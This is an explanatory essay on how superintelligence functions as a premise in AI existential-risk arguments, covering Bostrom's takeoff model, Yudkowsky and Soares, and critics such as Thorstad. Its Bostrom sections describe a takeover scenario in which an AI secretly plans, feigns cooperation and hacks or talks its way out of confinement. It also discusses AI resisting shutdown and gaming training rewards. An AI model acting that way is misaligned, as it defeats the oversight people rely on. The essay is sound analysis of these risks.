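# Superintelligence as a premise in arguments for existential risk from AI

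## What the premise of superintelligence does in an argument for existential risk

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans across most or all cognitive work. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass humans in every intellectual activity, and he expected the first one to be the last invention people would need to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his name for it became the usual one. Many researchers have since argued that such a system could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

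Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which retells the history from Good to Bostrom, notes that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. This causes trouble because different arguments about AI risk need different levels of capability. An argument that works for a system far above human level may fail for one that only matches a competent person.

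### Three premises

Most arguments that end in an AI-caused existential catastrophe have a common form, whatever their details:

1. Some AI will have enough capability to defeat or displace humanity.
2. Its goals, or the goals of the people who use it, will conflict with human interests.
3. Nothing will stop it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, arrive at an argument of nearly the same form by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways. Science may hit a barrier before AI becomes powerful enough, or humanity may ban the research, and in both cases the capability premise fails. Powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, so that the conflict never arises. Or people may reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity, which defeats the third premise. They compare these four ways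 to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and humanity survives if any one layer holds.

Because the conclusion needs all three premises, its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(conflict, given capability) × P(no one stops it, given both)

If, for illustration, each factor is one half, the chance of catastrophe by this route is one in eight. If someone then proved that superintelligence is coming and could defeat humanity, the first factor would rise to one, but the chance of catastrophe would rise only to one in four. Cappelen and colleagues also build their estimate from conditional probabilities, assuming at each layer that the earlier ones have failed.

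Superintelligence belongs entirely to the first factor. The term describes what a system can do, not what it is trying to do or who might be able to switch it off. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes these matters. It stipulates an AI with the capacity to dominate humanity, and then needs a separate argument to show that the system would use that capacity. If the same system had the final goal of saving humans from harm, it could still disempower humanity but would have no reason to. The stipulated system is an AGI, so the capability premise can be true without a superintelligent system.

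Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe three ways for AI systems to gain large amounts of power, only the first of which requires superintelligence. The first is to be radically more capable than the smartest humans. The second is to be numerous, since software is easy to copy and many cooperating systems could hold a lot of power between them. The third is to receive power from people who find the systems useful, as when a military hands over control of its drones.

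Some versions of the argument obscure this structure by putting more than one claim into a single premise. The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstructed the case for existential risk in a journal article, which one of them summarised online in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* Their first premise makes two claims, that superintelligence is possible and that it would be out of human control. The second has the same role in the argument as "nothing will stop it".

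A high enough level of capability makes the third premise easier to defend. Cappelen and colleagues argue that arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that people can make these mechanisms only so reliable. But this is a further argument with its own evidence and weaknesses. One weakness is that humans may not be the only ones who could stop such systems. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the four survival stories may omit some survivable futures, such as those in which many superhuman systems coexist, and that an estimate based on the stories may therefore be too high.

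### Where the conflict comes from

Researchers usually describe one of two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Either people use a capable AI to do great harm, or the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls misalignment the more prominent concern in the literature and notes that this scenario typically assumes AGI or superintelligence.

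Misalignment can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, developers let a system attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. Bales and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. First, the score may reward the wrong thing. Developers who wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points without winning. Second, the score may be fine, but the system may learn a goal that only happens to fit its training. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters, and kept gathering them where there were no monsters and the shields were useless.

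Two claims connect small failures like these to a conflict with humanity as a whole. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at finding effective means to whatever end a system has. If he is right, we cannot assume that a system will become benevolent as it becomes more intelligent.

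Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It would benefit from money, which buys research assistants and computers, and from staying switched on. Such a system could compete with people for resources and influence even though its goal doesn't refer to them. Much of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument concerns whether such indifference is enough to make an AI dangerous. Both claims are disputed, and both concern goals, so a critic can reject either one and still expect superintelligence next year.

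In cases of misuse, the conflicting goals belong to people rather than to the AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing. The five groups are killings intended by a state, by another institution, by an individual, by the AI itself, and by nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. In the first three, the AI may be doing exactly what it was told by its human operator, meaning the person, company or government that runs the system and gives it instructions.

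These arguments also end in different outcomes. In a takeover, AI systems, or people using them, gain control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse, though this need not kill anyone. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and a loss of political control that leaves private life largely free. They count the first three as existential but not the last. How capable AI must be for the argument to reach its conclusion depends on which outcomes count as existential.

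### Four questions about capability

The meaning of "far more capable than humans" depends on whom a system surpasses, in which domains, by how much, and what that margin is enough to do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces its definition of superintelligence with similar questions about tasks, types of intelligence and which humans to compare. What a system's superiority would enable it to do is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for an argument about catastrophe.

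Superintelligence may mean superiority to one person, to the best experts, or to humanity working together. Writers differ even over which humans to compare AGI with. *From AGI to ASI* describes an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, which is a far higher bar, since no single human is the best at most things. A takeover argument needs a comparison with humanity working together, which neither definition makes. An AI that outperforms any individual virologist or general does not necessarily outperform a government that employs thousands of both and can cut the power.

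Definitions of superintelligence differ in which domains they require. Bostrom's full definition covers virtually all domains of interest, but *AI as IA* (2025) points out that he also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans at one kind of task and can do nothing else. *From AGI to ASI* excludes such systems, citing AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as an example. For the capability premise, some domains matter much more than others. Bales and colleagues argue that the system doesn't need unified general intelligence or consciousness, so long as it is very good at tasks that help it gain power. They suggest "supercapability" as a better word than "superintelligence".

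*By how much?* Estimates of the gap range from slight to zoological. Rendall and colleagues imagine a superintelligence perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper, used a graded scale: AI for human level, AI+ for a system that surpasses most humans, AI++ for one far beyond human level. He gets from AI+ to AI++ by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. His argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Writing *I* for the intelligence available and *C* for design ability, that is

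C = a × I, for some positive constant a.

Bales and colleagues point out that the equation makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied, and perhaps it doesn't. If minds can only be ranked, "ten times smarter than us" is meaningless, even though "smarter than us" is not. Cappelen and colleagues also worry that learning, reasoning, language and creativity may not add up to a single quantity. They mention a way around the difficulty, which they credit to Bostrom. Speed can be multiplied, so we can imagine a mind that has the same thoughts as a human but runs a trillion times faster.

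The capability threshold in an argument for existential risk is the level of ability at which the danger is supposed to begin. It depends on what a system must be able to do, which an author can specify by listing feats. Bales and colleagues mention running sophisticated misinformation campaigns, inventing military technologies and making money on the stock market. An author can also specify it by the result, as Cappelen and colleagues do when they define "extremely powerful" systems as those with the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. This definition guarantees that any system above the threshold is dangerous enough for the argument, but it does not establish which systems those are or whether they would resemble a superintelligence.

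A system can rank high on some of the four measures and low on others. A chess program can beat every living human, and even a committee of grandmasters, by a wide margin. In whom it surpasses and by how much, it is as superhuman as any system in the literature on superintelligence. But its domain is only chess, its superiority is enough only to win chess games, and anyone can turn it off. The opposite combination is also possible. Cappelen and colleagues ask the reader to imagine millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. None of them is superior to an able person, but together they might be able to destroy humanity.

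### How often public arguments use the premise

Three researchers have tried to break public arguments about AI into their component claims and count them. Their study, first released in December 2025 and since extended, uses the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews, often several hours long, with guests who include AI researchers, executives and critics. The sample covers 491 of the 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

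The researchers had two language models separately summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then break the summary into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion and the stated or unstated premises that lead to it. Each premise was labelled by type, such as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The models then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story.

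On existential risk, 106 conclusions were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The most common pessimistic story, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, relied on an intelligence gap, in which people cannot control a vastly more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit them. The chain counts for all 32 pessimistic stories add up to 115, and these two stories make up about a sixth of that total.

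That share probably understates how much the pessimists rely on superhuman AI. Another 10 chains describe self-improving systems that escape human control, and 9 more describe progress so fast that superhuman AI arrives before adequate safeguards. But 7 speakers worried mainly about a few companies or states controlling powerful AI, a danger that depends on who the operator is. The students also checked only the extraction of the chains, not the sorting into stories, and podcast guests are not a random sample of any group.

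The optimists' replies challenged all three premises. Ten speakers denied that there is a credible near-term path to superintelligence, five argued that AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat, and four argued that human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk. The guests argued about what a superintelligence would do and when it would arrive, and seldom about what one is. When the researchers paired optimists with pessimists and traced each clash to its root, causal claims accounted for 40 percent of the roots, forecasts for 26 percent, and definitions for about 4 percent.

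## Bostrom's argument from an intellect far above human level

The definition of superintelligence has changed since 1965, and some of the changes affect the argument for risk. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He compares the machine with one person at a time, though that person may be the cleverest alive. Because "all the intellectual activities" includes designing machines, such a machine could also design better machines than people can. From this Good inferred an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided, in the passage as Bostrom quotes it, that the machine is docile enough to tell people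 how to control it.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence went through several versions. In a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, defined it as a general intelligence far better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". In the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), he settled on any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

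The book's definition replaces "the best human brains" in the 1998 wording with "humans", which leaves open whether the comparison is with an average adult, a Nobel laureate or everyone at once. It also drops wisdom, which Bostrom now describes as getting the important things approximately right and argues a very capable system could lack. Under the 1998 wording, a critic could have objected that a generally wise machine would not destroy humanity for a trivial goal. The new definition's "virtually all" is also weaker than Good's "all". A system could meet it and still be no better than people at designing AI, so Bostrom has to argue for the intelligence explosion separately.

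David Chalmers's 2010 scale goes from human-level AI to AI+ and then to AI++, which he puts at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step to AI+ assumes that whatever method produced human-level AI can be extended, for instance with better algorithms or more computing power. The step to AI++ relies on the proportionality between intelligence and design ability given earlier, which lets each generation improve on the last by the same percentage. At 10 percent a generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. If the gain instead shrinks by a tenth each time, to 9 percent, then 8.1 percent, and so on, intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

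### Faster, more numerous or better minds

A speed superintelligence, one of three forms Bostrom distinguishes, can do what a human mind does, only faster. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, noted in *Superintelligence 5* that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. If it thought a million times faster than a person, a phone call to a distant place would feel as slow to it as flying there feels to a human.

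A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom counts companies, countries and even humanity as a whole as existing systems, so the threshold is high. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive on MegaEarth at once.

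The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people and chimpanzees, which isn't due to speed or numbers, since no quantity of chimpanzees working together would produce a legal code. He suspects that some problems are also beyond any number of ordinary humans, and doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

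By definition, only the collective form must outperform present-day civilization. The other two need only outperform a human mind, and a mind vastly smarter than any one person could still be worse than humanity at running a war. Bostrom connects the forms through what he calls indirect reach, meaning what a system could do after first building the technology it needs. Any of the three could eventually create the others. He adds that humans could eventually create all three, if they can eventually build any superintelligence. A superintelligence would create the other forms much sooner, which is why much of his argument depends on speed.

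### The argument of the book

The book sets out its case over several chapters and never states it as a numbered argument, so readers have reconstructed it. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped it as three claims that together support a takeover: a superintelligence would have the means to control the Earth's resources, its abilities would not determine its goals, and almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, starts further back, with how quickly the system gets so capable. Combined, the two versions run as follows:

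1. Once a machine reaches human level, it will probably become far more intelligent than humans within a few years at most, and perhaps within days.
2. A rise as quick as that will probably give one project, or the machine itself, a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The machine's final goals could be almost anything, and almost any final goal gives it reason to take resources and resist interference.
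4. So unless people work out in advance how to control it, the default outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom calls the rise in the first premise a takeoff. It begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has today's information and tools, and it ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to negotiate treaties and try out different safeguards. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so humanity's fate depends on the preparations people have already made. He thinks a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

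A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gets one depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which rival superpowers competed in the twentieth century, and estimated that the second country trailed the first by one to 60 months. A takeoff lasting a few days would be shorter than almost any such gap, so the leader would finish before its nearest rival began. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. He also expects an AI to keep a lead more easily than a human organisation does, because its parts share its goals and won't sell secrets to a competitor. Karnofsky's argument, by contrast, requires only smaller advantages.

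The third premise combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, lists the means that Bostrom expects very different agents to seek: self-preservation, keeping their current goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Brundage compares the resulting danger to a genie that does what people asked for rather than what they wish they had asked for. An AI told to keep humans safe and happy might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips, an example he takes from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong.

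The conclusion describes what happens by default, and most of the rest of the book is about how to avoid that outcome. Bostrom thinks humanity would get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals. This follows from the second premise, since nobody could stop a system that can dominate the whole world. Most arguments of this kind need to show that a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that nobody can prevent it from doing so, and that its goals conflict with those of humans. A decisive strategic advantage establishes the first two, so only the conflict of goals needs separate support.

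### Six superpowers and a takeover

What would the machine have to be good at? Bostrom names six skills, which he calls superpowers when a system has them to a sufficient degree:

- *Intelligence amplification* is the ability to make itself more intelligent.
- *Strategizing* covers planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
- *Social manipulation* would win it human helpers, or persuade the people guarding it to let it out.
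- *Hacking* would get it money, computing power and control of other people's machines.
- *Technology research* could produce weapons and surveillance systems.
- *Economic productivity* would earn it the money to buy influence and equipment.

Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8* that Bostrom counts one of these skills as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization.

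His takeover scenario has four stages. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still depends on them for most of the work. In the second, it becomes better at designing AI than they are, and an intelligence explosion gives it the remaining superpowers. In the third, it secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and if necessary talks or hacks its way out of confinement. In the fourth, once secrecy no longer helps it, it acts openly. It might attack with a weapon it has already spread around the world. If it is sure that people cannot interfere, it might not attack at all, and humanity could die out as the system covers the planet with solar panels, reactors and computers.

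Bostrom illustrates the later stages with a story he credits to Yudkowsky. An AI works out which DNA sequences yield proteins that will fold into useful molecular parts. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials they send. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom points out that only the molecular engineering requires more than human ability, since people fool gullible strangers on the internet every day. AlphaFold, a specialized Google DeepMind program, has since learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. This covers part of the first step, but the AI in the story must also design new proteins for new purposes. Bostrom offers the story only as an illustration, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could.

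### How quickly intelligence could grow

All of this depends on the second stage, for which Bostrom gives a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R, where *I* is intelligence and *t* is time. Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance.

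The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the people running the project and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply more than everyone else combined. Beyond that point, each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort going into the next gain.

Suppose that after the crossover the system supplies all the effort to improve itself, and that this effort equals its intelligence (O = I). The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. In the table below, intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1 and time is in years, so in every case intelligence initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year.

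| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | Time to reach 10 times | Time to reach 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | 10.8 months | just under 12 months |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | dI/dt = I | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises with the square root (R = √I) | dI/dt = √I | 4.3 years | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | dI/dt = 1 | 9 years | 999 years |

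With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and each doubling takes about eight months. If recalcitrance falls in proportion, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and mathematically intelligence becomes infinite after exactly one year. In the last two rows, which show diminishing returns, a thousandfold increase takes a lifetime or longer, but a tenfold increase takes only 4.3 years in one case and nine in the other. It is unclear what ten times human intelligence would mean, but if it were enough to be dangerous, returns could diminish considerably without removing the danger.

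In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls. The capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort, so an hour of work adds twice as much capacity after each doubling, and recalcitrance halves with each doubling. If the trend continues past the crossover, where the system's own effort is added to the human effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months.

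This example also shows why takeoff speed matters so much for the second premise. With steady 18-month doublings, a project six months ahead of its rival is always about 26 percent more capable. In Bostrom's example, when the leader reaches a thousand times its crossover level, a rival six months behind on the same curve has reached about four times that level.

Bostrom suggests several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. By the time someone writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. The system might also learn a great deal quickly by reading the internet, and some programming insight could turn out to be the last missing piece. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace called the chapter's case for faster takeoffs weak. She argued that developers had probably used up the spare hardware and content already, and that either would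 give only a single boost in any case. She was right at least about the content, because developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start, so that gain comes before human level.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that they would then improve very fast for very long. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth in the past isn't enough, because such growth often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite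 by 2026.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI ones would not help much, because the remaining ideas would still be hard to find.

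Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Chips also run into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, has a related reason to doubt that any single project would race ahead. He thinks intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

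Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

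Chalmers supports his proportionality claim with a single comparison: Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Bostrom, in his 18-month example, treats growth in hardware as growth in intelligence and assumes that research effort was constant. By 2014, doubling the capacity of a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, and Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

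The point about effort is weaker than it looks, because Thorstad's figure is for the effort per doubling and Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit. If capacity doubled every two years, it grew about three million times between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of that period therefore added about three million times as many units as one at the start, for only 18 times the effort, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell. On average, each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and their effort doubled whenever their capacity did, they would have twice the effort available for a doubling that needed only about 14 percent more. Growth would speed up, at least until the physical limits slowed it.

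That reply works only if intelligence keeps pace with hardware, so the objection depends on Thorstad's claim that it does not. If each doubling of hardware adds only one unit of intelligence, the extra effort soon falls short of the extra difficulty and growth slows. But his evidence for this claim depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Nobody has shown whether ratings or odds better track the ability to design AI or to take over the world.

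Diminishing returns do not defeat the argument by themselves. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of rapid growth, including Tom Davidson and David Roodman, build them into their models. If AI supplies more and more researchers, total effort can grow faster than the problems get harder. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are better evidence on this than the history of chips. They also help show how current systems compare with Google DeepMind's 2026 definition.

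These replies show only that the historical record does not rule out an intelligence explosion, so Bostrom's first premise still has little positive support. Thorstad says that an argument without that premise would have to explain how one system could come to dominate when others had time to catch up, how less powerful machines could still cause an existential catastrophe, and why people should act now on a more distant danger.

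### What level the argument needs

Bostrom's definition requires superiority only to "humans", but his argument requires superiority to the rest of civilization, including any other AI systems civilization has. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 8* that, by Bostrom's reckoning, a patient, careful and unopposed agent could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. But an AI opposed by eight billion people and their governments needs far more than that.

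Bostrom's argument doesn't require the AI to start out better than humans in virtually every domain, and some domains, such as poetry, are irrelevant to it. He allows that the seed AI may be below human level in most respects but have a particular talent for programming and AI research. Intelligence amplification would then give it the other superpowers. He thinks strategizing and social manipulation together could also give it the remaining superpowers, for example by getting people to work on improving the system.

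Bostrom suspects that building a machine with even one superpower would require solving general intelligence first, in which case a system with the few skills that matter would also have most of the others. A system that did start with narrow abilities would have to acquire the missing ones before anyone reacted. If Thorstad is right that self-improvement would be slow, the system would need several superpowers from the start, or years in which nobody noticed what it was doing.

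Bostrom suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be like the gap between a person and a beetle or a worm. He also points out that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, and it might only be very good at IQ tests. The argument works only if the AI's margin is large enough that the rest of the world cannot catch up or fight back in time. The margin required depends on how well prepared the world is, so no fixed multiple of human intelligence can serve as the capability threshold.

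Bostrom's argument requires a superintelligence to be capable of complete world domination, the most demanding standard an argument of this kind could set. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks what happens if the comparison is more like an elephant and a mouse. Bostrom also reasons that a modest improvement in our ancestors' brains gave humans command of the planet. Davis answers that much larger increases in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect.

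## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from an indifferent superintelligence

Bostrom's argument relies on a rapid rise in capability, which critics have mostly attacked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to do without that step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every human will die, whether the AI improved quickly or slowly and whether or not it bears people ill will. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's conclusion but consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

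### Prediction and steering

The book divides intelligence into prediction, which is working out what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about some outcome. It defines a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem. The exceptions are problems on which people already do about as well as anything could, such as noughts and crosses.

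This definition does not mention consciousness or a resemblance to human thought. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine, which people identify by what it does. Rocket engines and hamster muscles both produce motion but have almost nothing in common inside. In the same way, the stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the state of a chessboard.

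They separate the two because only prediction has a right answer. Suppose the sky will be blue tomorrow with a probability of 80 percent, and a forecaster earns points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happens. Honesty then earns 0.68 points on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while announcing 100 percent earns 0.8, so the rule rewards false certainty. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, a forecaster who announces *p* can expect

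0.8 × ln(p) + 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The expected score is highest when *p* is 0.8. An honest forecast now scores about −0.50, and a forecast of 99 percent scores −0.93. Developers train language models with this logarithmic rule, and any two systems that score very well under it will make similar forecasts when given the same information.

Steering means acting to bring about an outcome, and two opposing generals can be equally skilled at it while pursuing opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their rough summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the utility function can be anything. So they expect more data and computing power to fix an AI's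 false beliefs but not its bad goals. They also doubt that developers could avoid the danger by building a system that only predicts, because good predictions require experiments and experiments require plans.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, calls this a sleight of hand that hides the conclusion inside the definition of intelligence. The definition does build in part of the orthogonality thesis, since it deliberately leaves the AI's goal open. But an AI that expertly pursued human flourishing would be just as superintelligent. In a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky warned against inferring what a superintelligence would do from what it could do. His example is that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, but showing that it would requires a further argument.

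### Why an AI need not hate anyone

Much of the further argument comes from another 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot whose only purpose is to play good chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources regardless of anyone's safety, all to win more games.

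Omohundro expected advanced systems of almost any design to try to improve themselves, act rationally, keep their goals unchanged, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom later called much the same idea instrumental convergence. In his essay, Yudkowsky described what this means for people, writing that an AI need not hate or love you, because you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else".

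The book's version of the argument begins with training. Developers do not write an AI's goals, and nobody can tell what it will pursue by reading the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to energy-rich food, which helped them survive and have children. People later used chemistry to make sweeteners that contain no energy. Someone watching early humans eat fruit could not have told whether they were after the energy or the taste. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is likewise impossible to tell, from watching an AI in training, what it will choose when it has new options.

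In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2025) objects that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, and that their misbehaviour so far has been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI which acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't therefore 95 percent nice, since it may have many other reasons to act that way. Both sides expect good behaviour from systems that people can still correct, so seeing it does little to settle the disagreement.

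Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that hardly any goals would give an AI a reason to look after people. They illustrate this with imaginary aliens who care deeply that every nest contains a correct number of stones, such as a prime number. Humans could understand this preference perfectly and still never count the stones in their own houses. An AI whose goals don't refer to people would look after them only if that were the most efficient way to get something else, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost never would be.

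*But why would the AI kill us*, a forum post, gives three reasons to doubt that an indifferent superintelligence would leave us alone just because the universe is large and the Earth is a tiny part of it. First, plants and animals contain usable energy, and an AI gathering energy can take theirs as well as the sun's. Second, if the AI encloses the sun to collect all the light, the Earth freezes, even if the AI never touches anyone. Third, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. This third reason would apply even to an AI that had no use for anybody's atoms.

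Finally, the argument requires that humanity lose to the AI. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves against them but could easily predict who would win. They expect the same of an AI that steers the real world, so they don't think they need to know its plan. The comparison favors the AI, because chess gives both players the same pieces. A grandmaster would expect to beat an engine that started without its queen. People start with the factories, armies and power stations, so the AI would need enough skill to overcome that advantage.

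### Hostile, indifferent and well-meaning AIs

Hardly anyone in this debate relies on a hostile AI, meaning one that would harm people as an end in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, because badly specified goals, misuse and careless institutions can all do the damage without hatred. Hostility would still affect the capability threshold, because a hostile AI would kill people even at some loss to itself, while an indifferent one has a reason to kill them only when it gains more than it loses.

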